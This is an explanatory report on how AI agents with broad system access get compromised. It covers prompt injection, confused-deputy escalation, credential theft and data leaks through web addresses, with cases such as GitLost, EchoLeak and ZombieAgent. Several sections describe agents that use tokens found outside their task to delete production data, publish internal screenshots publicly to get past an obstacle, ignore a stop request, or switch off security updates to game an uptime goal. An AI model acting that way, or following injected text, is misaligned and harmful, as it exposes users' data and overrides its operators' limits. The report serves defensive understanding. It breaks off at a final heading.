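# Security and compliance failures from compromised AI agents with broad system access

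## What is an AI agent with broad access, and how does one become compromised?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can also query a database, send an e-mail, open a web page or change a file, and it may take many such steps before anyone checks the outcome. An agent has broad access when it has permission to read or change much more than its current task requires. It is compromised when an attacker gains influence over its behaviour, credentials or components. The potential harm depends largely on the agent's access. For example, a compromised agent that can read a hospital's records and send e-mail can leak those records, which would do more harm than leaking a single calendar.

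Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote joint guidance on these risks, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But the use of agents is already growing in healthcare and financial services, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

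### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs ordinary software to connect it to tools such as databases. An agent uses a tool by making a tool call, which is a request to other software, such as a database query, an e-mail or a web request. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe how this works in agents they built at Google DeepMind. The software runs the model on all the text accumulated so far, extracts a tool call from the output, executes the call, appends the result to the text, and runs the model again.

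The accumulated text, called the model's context, contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier steps and whatever the tools have returned. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, stresses that an agent may repeat this loop several times for a single request, adding new data each time. Anything a tool returns can therefore influence later actions. For example, an e-mail sent in the sixth round can depend on a web page retrieved in the second.

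Take an invented clinic group with 40,000 patients. Its booking agent works for the reception staff. A receptionist asks it to deal with the morning's booking e-mails, and the software places that request in the context together with the clinic's standing instructions and the first message. The model produces a database query for the patient's record. The software runs the query and appends the record. The model next produces a request for a referring hospital's web page, to check what the patient must bring, and finally an e-mail to the patient that offers a time. The agent's permissions go well beyond these steps:

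| Tool | What a booking needs | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient database | One patient's name, contact details and appointments | Read every field of all 40,000 records, diagnoses and test results included |
| E-mail | Read booking requests and reply to the patient | Read the booking inbox and send any text or attachment to any address |
| Web browser | Open a few known pages | Open any address on the internet |

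There is an ordinary reason for each permission, but together they let the agent send private records to the outside world. Strangers can also put text into the model's context through the inbox and the web.

### Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

Older software had a version of this problem, called SQL injection. Many websites store data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL, and in the 1990s attackers found that text typed into a web form could run as a command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before any user's text goes in, so the database can only treat that text as data.

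Language models do not separate commands from data the way SQL databases can. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far, and that nothing in this process marks which text is a command and which is data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that natural language lacks the kind of grammar that lets a SQL parser tell code from data, and that training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

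Developers label the parts of the context with tags that mark text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activity reflects those labels. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on that activity while the model processed identical passages under different labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. With correct labels, the probes gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with every label removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words, so the style of the text had outweighed its label.

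That case study concerns one open-weight model, but Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Better training can lower such rates, but *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that it cannot bring them to zero in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space with nothing to enforce a separation. The proof rules out a guarantee within the model, but it allows for very low failure rates and for systems in which something outside the model enforces the separation. Similarly, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the labels, delimiters and written warnings in current use as helpful,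 but not as a hard security boundary.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it came from someone with no authority to instruct it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the agent itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to company machines. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and, in the same request, to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

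In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a document, e-mail or web page that the agent processes, and so needs no access to the agent itself. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, and the recruiter's model follows it when scoring the candidates. At the clinic, a receptionist who typed a request for a celebrity's test results would be attempting direct injection, while a stranger who planted instructions in a booking e-mail, or on a page the agent opens, would be attempting indirect injection.

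Indirect injection can also reach many agents at once. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 that an attacker can send one e-mail to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. The victim may not notice the attack. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply met set conditions, chiefly that it gave no sign of that action. Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks in about 272,000 attempts, and at least some succeeded against each of the 13 models. The competitors knew far more about their targets than a real attacker usually would, so the results show that such attacks are possible but are weak evidence of how often they happen.

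Newer models resist these attacks better. On a benchmark drawn from such competitions, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. The same report describes an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and allowed 200 tries at each scenario. It succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios, and in 18 of 40 with an extra layer of detection switched on. Kurakin and colleagues reach a similar result with a different method. They find that human testers now rarely get through the most robust models, but stronger automated attackers still do. An organisation that connects an agent to an open inbox has to plan for repeated attempts, even if each one is unlikely to succeed.

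### Stolen credentials and tampered components

An attacker can also take control without injecting any text. An agent proves its identity to a database or mail server with a secret key or an access token, a credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. Anyone with a copy of either can act as the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute thefts to organisations leaving keys unchanged for long periods, sharing them among several agents or protecting them poorly. The attack bypasses the model, so the model's training and instructions can't prevent it. A thief with the clinic's database key could copy the records while the agent kept booking appointments as usual.

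Other attacks come through a tampered tool or other component. Tools return text to the model's context, so an attacker who controls a tool can feed the model instructions on every call. A tool's description also matters because models more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions. The agencies' guidance describes a procurement agent with access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments that no ordinary user could approve. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy.

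An agent can also be compromised through a component that is not part of it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports on research by the firm Manifold Security into Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside a web browser. Another extension in the same browser could imitate a user's click and start one of the assistant's built-in tasks, because the assistant did not check that the click was genuine. These tasks could read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

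To find out where weaknesses of this kind originate, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant on two popular open-source agent frameworks. It then ran the same nine attack scenarios against both versions, and most of the weaknesses appeared in both. Unit 42 attributes them to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools. It adds that attacks do not always require prompt injection, because loosely written instructions can leave an agent open to requests it should have refused. The results suggest that an organisation will not remove these weaknesses by changing frameworks, although a demonstration on a purpose-built assistant cannot show how common they are in real products.

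### Compromise, error and excess

Similar harm can occur without an attacker. Suppose the clinic's agent e-mails 300 patient records to an outside address. If an instruction hidden in an incoming message caused this, the agent was compromised. If the agent confused two doctors with the same surname, it made an error. Or perhaps a receptionist asked the agent to fill a cancelled slot and, on its own initiative, it sent a specialist the whole waiting list to ask whose case was most urgent. That would be excess, because the agent went beyond its instructions in pursuit of the task.

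The joint guidance illustrates excess with an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming. OpenAI's safety report on the GPT-6 Astra model (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The older GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a disclosure of data, in 18.8% of runs, and Astra did so in 3.4%. Written rules on when to stop and ask the user reduced those figures to 8.0% and 3.0%. The rules did not reduce Astra's disclosures of data, however; the rate was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

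An agent that exceeds its authorisation can affect systems outside the organisation running it. OpenAI describes a security exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute authorised agents to attack a set of simulated networks and gave them live internet access for downloading tools. The review identified 19 events outside the authorised networks, although no one had hijacked the agents. Two of the events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

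The clinic's e-mail log would show the same sender, recipient and attachment in each case, and the disclosure is the same for the patients, but the clinic has to respond differently. After a compromise, it must find out how the attacker got in and replace the agent's credentials. An error requires correcting the data or the instruction, and excess requires tighter limits on what the agent may do. Ambiguous instructions make error and excess hard to tell apart in practice, which is one reason to restrict permissions without waiting to find out which one occurred.

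### Why organisations grant broad access

Organisations grant much of this broad access for convenience. In the procurement example, the organisation grants wide access "to reduce friction". The agencies' other examples are just as mundane: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox. Narrow permissions take effort to define and cause visible failures whenever the agent needs something outside them, while excess permissions cause no such failures.

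Shared service accounts make the problem worse. A service account is a login for software rather than a person. Suppose the clinic already had one for its reporting software, which needs every record, and the technician who set up the booking agent reused it. The agent would then have access to every record, including test results, without anyone having decided that it should.

Organisations do not always recheck an agent's permissions after deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe organisations that review permissions only when the agent goes live, and systems that check an agent's rights once at start-up and rely on the stored result afterwards. Meanwhile, the agent gains new tools, and other agents start to depend on it.

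Limiting an agent's access poses some real difficulty, however. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to apply that rule when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions rather than broad access. A specific instruction helps, but it does not reduce what the agent is permitted to access. The clinic's agent can still open 40,000 records when a receptionist asks about one.

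### Improperly formed queries

An agent can do much of its damage through its queries, which can be "improperly formed" in three senses. In one sense, a web or search query may carry sensitive data. If the booking agent looks for a specialist by typing a patient's name and diagnosis into a search engine, the data leaves the clinic as soon as the request is sent. Khan, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Security Threats in Agentic AI System*, raised an early form of this concern, about companies whose queries to outside model providers inadvertently include personal or confidential information.

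Untrusted text may also run as a database command. This is SQL injection delivered through the agent, and Unit 42 used it to extract a table from its test assistant's database. Finally, a valid query may retrieve too much data. To find one patient's appointment, the agent might request every column of the patient table. Nothing has leaked at that point, but the agent's context now contains thousands of records that a later injected instruction could expose.

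A query with broken syntax, by contrast, usually fails, and the database returns an error instead of data. Dangerous queries are often valid, so a syntax check will pass them. Failed calls still deserve attention because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. David C recommends treating a run of failed calls as a possible early sign of an attack.

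## How does broad access turn one compromise into many unauthorised actions?

An agent's dangerous queries, e-mails, payments and file changes are often valid requests. The systems that receive them check whether the agent has permission, and an agent with broad access has permission for almost everything. An attacker who compromises the agent once can therefore use all its permissions without breaking into any other system. Security engineers explain this with the idea of the confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them.

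### The confused deputy, step by step

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the problem using a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, on a shared computer. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected system folder, so it had permission to write there. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing records file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records. The compiler was using both the user's permissions and its own, and nothing in the system determined which set applied to which file.

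*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent, at a user's request, accesses a resource that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. For example, an employee who may not open the personnel database could, without hidden text or a stolen password, ask an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent would retrieve them with its own administrative access.

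That definition covers users who have logged in. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also applies the term to agents that an outsider steers through injected content. The outsider starts with no permissions at all, so the attack gains even more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows such an attack through a group of agents that handle invoices:

1. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a task that requires only reading.
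2. The agent reads a message that contains an attacker's text.
3. The text requests something else, such as a payment.
4. The coordinating agent passes this request to a finance agent, but does not pass on the restriction to reading.
5. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service confirms that the credential is genuine. It cannot detect that the request originated in an e-mail.

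The decisive failure comes at step 4. The user had authorised only reading, but no software passed that limit on, so the finance agent worked with its full permissions. The check at step 6 identified which program was calling, but it should have established whether anyone with authority had asked for the payment.

Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, so the same input would cause the same fault every time. An agent is harder to test because its decisions depend on wording and can vary between runs. Its actions are also harder to trace to their source when authority passes through several people, agents and services, and when the attacker's request looks like ordinary content. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) adds that tools turn small deviations in how a model interprets its instructions into large effects, especially when permissions exceed what the task needs or last long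 after it ends.

### What enlarges the damage

Many agents run under the account of the person who starts them and inherit that person's permissions. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs from one another, attributes incidents at Amazon to this inheritance. Amazon's coding assistant Kiro had no narrower role of its own and received every permission of the engineer who launched it, so it could delete a live system if the engineer could. Amazon later required two people to approve every change to live systems.

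If the agent inherits only its user's permissions, the user cannot gain extra access by asking the agent, so the salary example no longer works. But inheritance does not protect against injected text, because an outsider who steers the agent gains all of the user's access. The damage then depends on who started the agent. At the clinic, the same malicious e-mail would do more damage if the system administrator were running the booking agent than if a receptionist were.

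A system can also cause damage by storing an "allow" decision at start-up and never rechecking it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer-support tickets. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on the stored decisions, so it can make sensitive account changes that should have needed a fresh check each time. In the clinic's case, if a manager withdrew the agent's right to send attachments, the agent could go on sending them until somebody restarted it.

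Agents that accept one another's messages without checking them can spread a compromise. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a household with a web-browsing agent from an outside supplier and another agent that controls a smart lock. The browsing agent has malicious standing instructions. When the user asks it an ordinary question, it also sends a hidden message to the lock agent, which unlocks the door even though the browsing agent has no permission to open anything.

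Designers can divide work among agents to keep one compromise from leading to many unauthorised actions. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a design in which an agent with few privileges gathers information, another reviews it, and only an agent with more privileges can take consequential actions. This division protects little if the last agent acts on whatever the earlier ones pass along. The paper therefore measures separately whether an attack gets past the reviewing agent and whether it ends in an unauthorised action. Even when an attack gets past review, software outside the models can still block the action.

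Poor separation between systems also lets a compromise spread. In the support-ticket scenario, the attacker moves from the compromised agent to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing isolates the agents from one another. NVIDIA's internal attack team spent six months assessing agents and repeatedly found some with no limits on outgoing network traffic and with passwords or keys exposed to the agent as plain text. Without those limits, an attacker can send stolen data out of the system. An exposed key can give the agent access that nobody meant it to have.

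Exposed keys can cause damage even without an attacker, as a case at the software company PocketOS shows. According to NHIMG, a group that studies the digital identities of software, a coding agent hit a credential error and searched its workspace for a credential that would work. It found a long-lived token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete production data and backups within nine seconds. The security company Aembit recommends that test credentials not work in live environments. Separation between organisations also matters. In 2025, thieves used tokens taken from Salesloft's Drift chatbot to enter the systems of Salesloft's customers.

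### The procurement scenario

The six agencies' May 2026 guidance combines several of these weaknesses in a hypothetical example of a procurement agent.

An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow can use all the agent's privileges. The attacker then uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. Other agents have come to trust the procurement agent's actions, and no alert goes off. The logs record a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work, which delays discovery.

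Access to both contracts and payments is particularly dangerous. Finance departments commonly give these two powers to different people so that nobody can both invent a debt and pay it. An attacker who controls this agent has both. A reviewer who compared a false payment with the contract might find that they matched, because the attacker had changed the contract first. The danger increases if the other agents process the payment without checking it themselves.

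The tool's "low-risk" rating makes sense if the organisation considers only what the tool does, but the tool returns text to an agent that can move money. The clinic could make the same mistake by rating a tool that looks up bus routes for patients as low-risk, because whatever text the tool returned would enter the context of an agent that can read 40,000 medical records.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do not specify how the attacker takes over the tool or estimate how likely the sequence is, but their scenario shows how the weaknesses combine. Narrower permissions would have limited the loss even if the attacker had still taken over the tool.

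### GitLost

A public demonstration with a similar structure appeared in July 2026. GitHub hosts developers' code in public and private repositories, and anyone can usually open an issue (a written report or request) in a public one. A new feature, GitHub Agentic Workflows, lets an AI agent respond to events such as new issues. Noma Labs, the research arm of Noma Security, found that an issue could make the agent disclose private code, and named the flaw GitLost.

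InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes an agent that read the title and text of an issue when someone assigned it, then posted a comment in reply. This job was modest, but the agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request but contained instructions for the agent. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and pasted its contents into a public comment.

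Kiteworks' *AI Agents Leak Private Data Without Hacking* reports that the attack required no password, account takeover or coding skill. GitHub had safeguards against such instructions, but the security researchers reworded them until one version got through. The attack was a proof of concept, and nothing was stolen from a victim.

GitHub changed its advice on configuring the feature more than it changed the feature itself. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported at first that no code fix existed and that GitHub had not documented the problem. According to Kiteworks, GitHub then updated its documentation, but Noma said the underlying design flaw remained when it published its findings. Forkast reports that GitHub's recommendations include giving each agent a token for a single repository and limiting what public-facing workflows can write. Organisations that do not follow this advice may remain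 exposed.

Press reports differed on where the fault lay. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) called it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) emphasised the customer's configuration. Kiteworks, which sells access controls and so has a commercial interest in the question, blames the agent's access rather than the model. The test largely supports that conclusion, because an agent that could read only the repository containing the issue could not have fetched the private file, whatever the issue said. A model that ignored the text would also have prevented this leak, but nobody can guarantee that a model will always do so.

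The clinic agent's database, inbox and outgoing e-mail give it private data, expose it to malicious text and let it send data out. An earlier demonstration, which the software developer Simon Willison wrote about in May 2025, exploited the same combination. A public GitHub issue led an agent to reveal the names of a user's private repositories. The agent reached GitHub through a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. Willison had worried that users would create this combination by using separate tools together, but GitHub's server provided all three elements at once.

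### Bishop Fox's support agent

*Otto Support*, from the security-testing firm Bishop Fox, looks at excessive privileges in a customer-support system that the firm built as a deliberately vulnerable practice challenge. The system has four permission levels, each with its own set of tools. A player begins without logging in and can reach only a few tools. Using one of them in the right way grants authenticated access, which makes more tools available.

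Every tool in such a system can work as its programmer intended. According to Bishop Fox, the weakness usually lies in offering certain tools together, since one harmless-looking function may give access to a more powerful one. The challenge demonstrates a route to greater access, but it involved no live product, harmed no customers, and does not measure how many real support agents have the same weakness. For real systems, the firm recommends that each privileged tool check the user's role itself, even if the system already hides the tool from unauthorised users.

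Bishop Fox also lists cases in which agents caused real damage by mistake, with no attacker involved. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a company's database. In March 2026, a coding agent with permission to manage a club's cloud infrastructure ran a command that removed the infrastructure, and the club lost two and a half years of data along with its automated snapshots. An attacker could have used these agents' permissions to do the same damage.

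### Exposure with no attacker

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by the news site TechRadar in November 2026, describes a coding assistant that leaked passwords without any attacker involved. When the assistant could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, it read all the variables on the computer, which are named settings that programs use and often include credentials. This exposed live passwords and tokens for a human-resources system, and the assistant repeatedly read whole configuration files across ten sessions. Part of the evidence is the assistant's own admission, which is less reliable than a log because a model can give a convincing but wrong account of its actions.

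Noma's researchers had to supply text that redirected the agent in GitLost, whereas the coding assistant failed after merely running into an obstacle. A filter that looked for malicious instructions would not have caught the second case, because there were none. In both cases, the agent could read far more than it needed.

Agents also published internal screenshots to get around obstacles. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the images came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked for before-and-after pictures of their changes, but GitHub's command-line program could not attach an image to a proposed change. The agents instead created public repositories, uploaded the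 pictures there and linked to them. The security company Glow, which discovered the images, found 93% of the cases under employees' personal accounts, where a check of their employer's own GitHub account would miss them.

Saved approvals in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, have also leaked credentials. Claude Code asks before it runs commands on a developer's machine, and TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) traces the leak to the option that stops it from asking again. Saved approvals can contain credentials, which become public if the approvals end up in a public repository. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. This count does not show how many of the secrets still worked or whether anyone misused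 them.

### The clinic agent's blast radius

An agent's blast radius is everything it could read, change or send before someone stops it. A simple estimate is the number of records it can reach multiplied by the number of things it can do with each. The clinic's agent can read all 40,000 records and send their contents anywhere. Suppose the clinic also gives the agent permission to change any part of any record so that it can move appointments. The agent can then read, send or change each record, which gives 40,000 × 3 = 120,000 possible combinations of a record and an action.

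| Access | Records | Actions on each | Combinations |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| One booking | 1 | Read, change, send | 3 |
| Present permissions | 40,000 | Read, send | 80,000 |
| Full access | 40,000 | Read, change, send | 120,000 |

The figure measures reach and is a poor guide to the likely number of steps. An attacker might read every record with one query and send them all in a few large attachments. The figure also leaves out some kinds of harm. For example, an attacker could send patients fraudulent payment requests from the clinic's own address.

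The combinations differ in severity, too. Reading a record may do no harm until information leaves the clinic. The clinic can restore a changed record from a backup if someone notices the change before a doctor relies on a false allergy or dose. It has no comparable way to recover test results sent by e-mail. Counting combinations still helps to compare restrictions. Removing the agent's power to change records reduces the 120,000 combinations to 80,000, while limiting it to the patient in question reduces them to three.

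### Would a human employee pose the same risk?

A receptionist with the same access as the agent could also read, change and send 40,000 records, so the blast radius is 120,000 for either of them. Clinics have long had to deal with careless or dishonest staff, and *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) points out that official US definitions of an insider threat depend on access, not intent. Under those definitions, an agent belongs in the same category as an employee. The two may still differ in how quickly they can do the maximum damage, how many organisations one fault affects, and how easily a stranger can trigger it.

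The clearest difference is speed. If a receptionist took 30 seconds to open and copy each record, copying all 40,000 would take about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour working days, and colleagues would have many chances to notice. The agent at PocketOS deleted data and backups in nine seconds. The comparison holds for staff who work through an ordinary booking screen, one patient at a time, but not for those with an export button, who could also copy the whole database quickly.

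Stopping an agent can also be difficult. In February 2026, according to Bishop Fox, an e-mail agent used by a director of AI alignment began planning to delete old messages in bulk. She tried to stop it from her phone, but it did not stop. The conversation had become too long, and the agent had lost track of an earlier instruction to ask before taking destructive actions.

One receptionist's bad habit normally affects one clinic, but copies of an agent can repeat the same behaviour wherever a similar obstacle appears, as the screenshots from more than 300 organisations demonstrate. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) relays a finding by the security company GitGuardian that AI-assisted code submissions in 2025 leaked secrets at twice the rate of human developers' submissions. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets, and people who use coding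 assistants may differ from other developers in experience or choice of projects, so the finding is weak evidence that the assistants caused the whole difference. It also concerns programming rather than reception work.

The comparison between agents and employees is less certain when it comes to being deceived by text. Employees fall for fraudulent e-mails, and Anthropic's figures suggest that its newest models resist nearly all single attempts at injection. A tired receptionist might do worse on any one message. But a receptionist who received twenty strange requests for patient files would probably become suspicious and call a colleague. An attacker can try many phrasings on an agent, as Noma's researchers did, and an agent that starts each session with no memory of the last will not recognise the pattern. A fair test would give employees and agents the same series of messages.

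Unlike agents, human staff can take bribes or hold a grudge against their employer, but they also have reasons for restraint because they can lose their jobs or face prosecution. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider while the agent appears to function normally.

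The objection also assumes that the receptionist would have this access. If a clinic would not let a new receptionist alter every diagnosis or email the whole patient database to strangers, it has no better reason to let its booking agent do so.

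## How does sensitive data leak through web addresses and search queries?

The booking agent can leak data through its web browser, even though the browser looks like the least dangerous of its tools. To open a page, the agent sends the server an address, which can contain any text the agent puts into it. An agent that can read patient records and open any page can therefore leak those records even if the clinic removes its access to e-mail.

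### The parts of a web address

Suppose someone wants to know when a pharmacy opens on Monday. Their browser might request this invented address:

`https://pharmacy.example/branches/hours?town=leeds&day=monday`

| Part | In this address | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Host | `pharmacy.example` | Identifies the server to contact |
| Path | `/branches/hours` | Identifies the page or function on that server |
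| Query string | `town=leeds&day=monday` | Gives the server details to work with |

The browser connects to the host and sends it the path and the query string. The server receives both before it replies, so it has the text even if it returns an error or an empty page. The "https" at the start means the connection is encrypted, which hides the path and query string from others on the network, but the server decrypts them. If an agent put a patient's name in place of "leeds", whoever ran the server would have the name, and to the clinic it would look as though a page had loaded.

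Such data usually goes in the query string, but the path works just as well, and several of the attacks described below used it. A filter that checks only the text after the question mark will miss those leaks.

### Where the copies end up

Many programs store or pass on the web addresses they handle. MITRE's *Use of GET Request Method With Sensitive Query Strings* (CWE-598 in a public catalogue of software weaknesses) lists browser history, web server logs and the Referer header as ways an address can be exposed. The Referer header tells a website which page a visitor came from, and it can include that page's query string. GitHub's *Sensitive data read from GET request* adds proxy servers, which relay traffic between users and websites, and the bookmarks and e-mails in which people save addresses. Analytics tools, which count a site's visitors, usually record the address of each page viewed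 and often send it to another company.

Security products can also copy web addresses. Pulse Security's *Sensitive data in URLs* examines services that scan links for malware and can expose the addresses they collect through threat-intelligence feeds. The firm looked at three and concluded that nobody could list all such services. It recommends designing applications so that knowing an address is never enough to open private data.

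These warnings are much older than AI agents, with MITRE's entry dating from 2006. RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110), a web standard, calls it unwise to put sensitive or personally identifiable information in an address. It notes that websites often prefer the POST method for sensitive forms because it carries the data in the body of the request. But POST makes replies harder to store for reuse, and it is meant for requests that may change something on the server. The IETF, which develops internet standards, has proposed another method that keeps a query out of the address, partly because addresses are more likely than request bodies to be logged.

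Developers still put sensitive data in query strings. GCVE's *Use of HTTP Request With Sensitive Query String* links 169 published vulnerabilities to the MITRE entry. That count includes only flaws that someone found, reported and classified. The examples in CVE Find's *CWE-598 Detail* include a security camera with a password in its query string and an automation product based on machine learning that sent sensitive information the same way.

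Sending data in the body of a POST request instead of in the web address leaves fewer stray copies, but the server still receives the data. POST is therefore a reasonable remedy when a patient fills in a form on the clinic's own website. It does not help when the server belongs to an attacker or an outside search company.

### Why agents make the problem worse

On an ordinary website, a programmer decides which data goes into an address. Anyone who reads the code can find a bad decision, and MITRE rates automated code analysis as highly effective at finding them. An agent composes addresses while it works, from whatever is in its context, so the clinic's code might contain only a general function for opening a page. A code scanner would find nothing wrong with that function.

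The agent may also have several ways to trigger a request to an address. It can open the page with its browsing tool. It can include an image in its reply, and the user's browser will request the image's address as soon as the reply appears. It can also offer a link, which the user has to click, but users normally see only the link's label and have little reason to distrust their own assistant.

In 2025, Willison wrote that he had seen this kind of theft demonstrated in a dozen products. Each had the same three elements as GitHub's server: private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. At the clinic, a malicious booking e-mail could lead the agent to read a patient's record and open a page whose address contained the test results. The agent would send no e-mail, so nothing unusual would appear in the clinic's mail log.

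### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their e-mail, files and chats and adding relevant passages to the model's context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security exploited this search by sending an employee an e-mail that contained instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal material. The model followed the instructions and placed sensitive information in the address of an image, which the employee's browser then requested.

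Microsoft had several safeguards against this, but each had a gap. A classifier screened messages for injected instructions but missed those that appeared to address a human reader. Copilot removed outside links from its replies but missed links written in some formats. The page could load images only from approved hosts, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request and so passed the data on.

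The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chat messages and the e-mails and files it had retrieved. Ravia calls it a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to open the e-mail or follow a link. However, the victim did have to ask Copilot something that brought up the attacker's message. Ravia compares the model to a privileged program that an unprivileged one uses to reach protected data, which makes the model another confused deputy.

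Aim contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes it as the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the attack worked on a product in everyday use, not that anyone lost data.

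### ZombieAgent

OpenAI's ChatGPT can connect to a user's e-mail, files and code repositories. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes several ways to steal data through these connections. In the main one, the attacker sends the user an e-mail with hidden instructions. When the user later asks ChatGPT for help with the inbox, ChatGPT reads the e-mail, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker by opening web addresses. The user doesn't click anything and may not see anything unusual. In another version, the instructions are in a file that the user shares with ChatGPT.

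The data at risk included the user's connected accounts, chat history and ChatGPT's memory, which stores notes between conversations. Radware, a security company, showed that a malicious file could write instructions into the memory that made ChatGPT leak data in later conversations too. OpenAI had tried to keep the memory and the connected accounts apart, but its rule worked only when ChatGPT used the accounts before the memory. Radware's researchers also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. A similar attack on a clinic could endanger patients as well as expose their data.

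In the EchoLeak attack, the user's browser made the request, so a company proxy could at least have recorded it. ChatGPT made its requests from OpenAI's servers, so they never passed through the employer's network and left no record on the employee's computer (Radware, 2026).

### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

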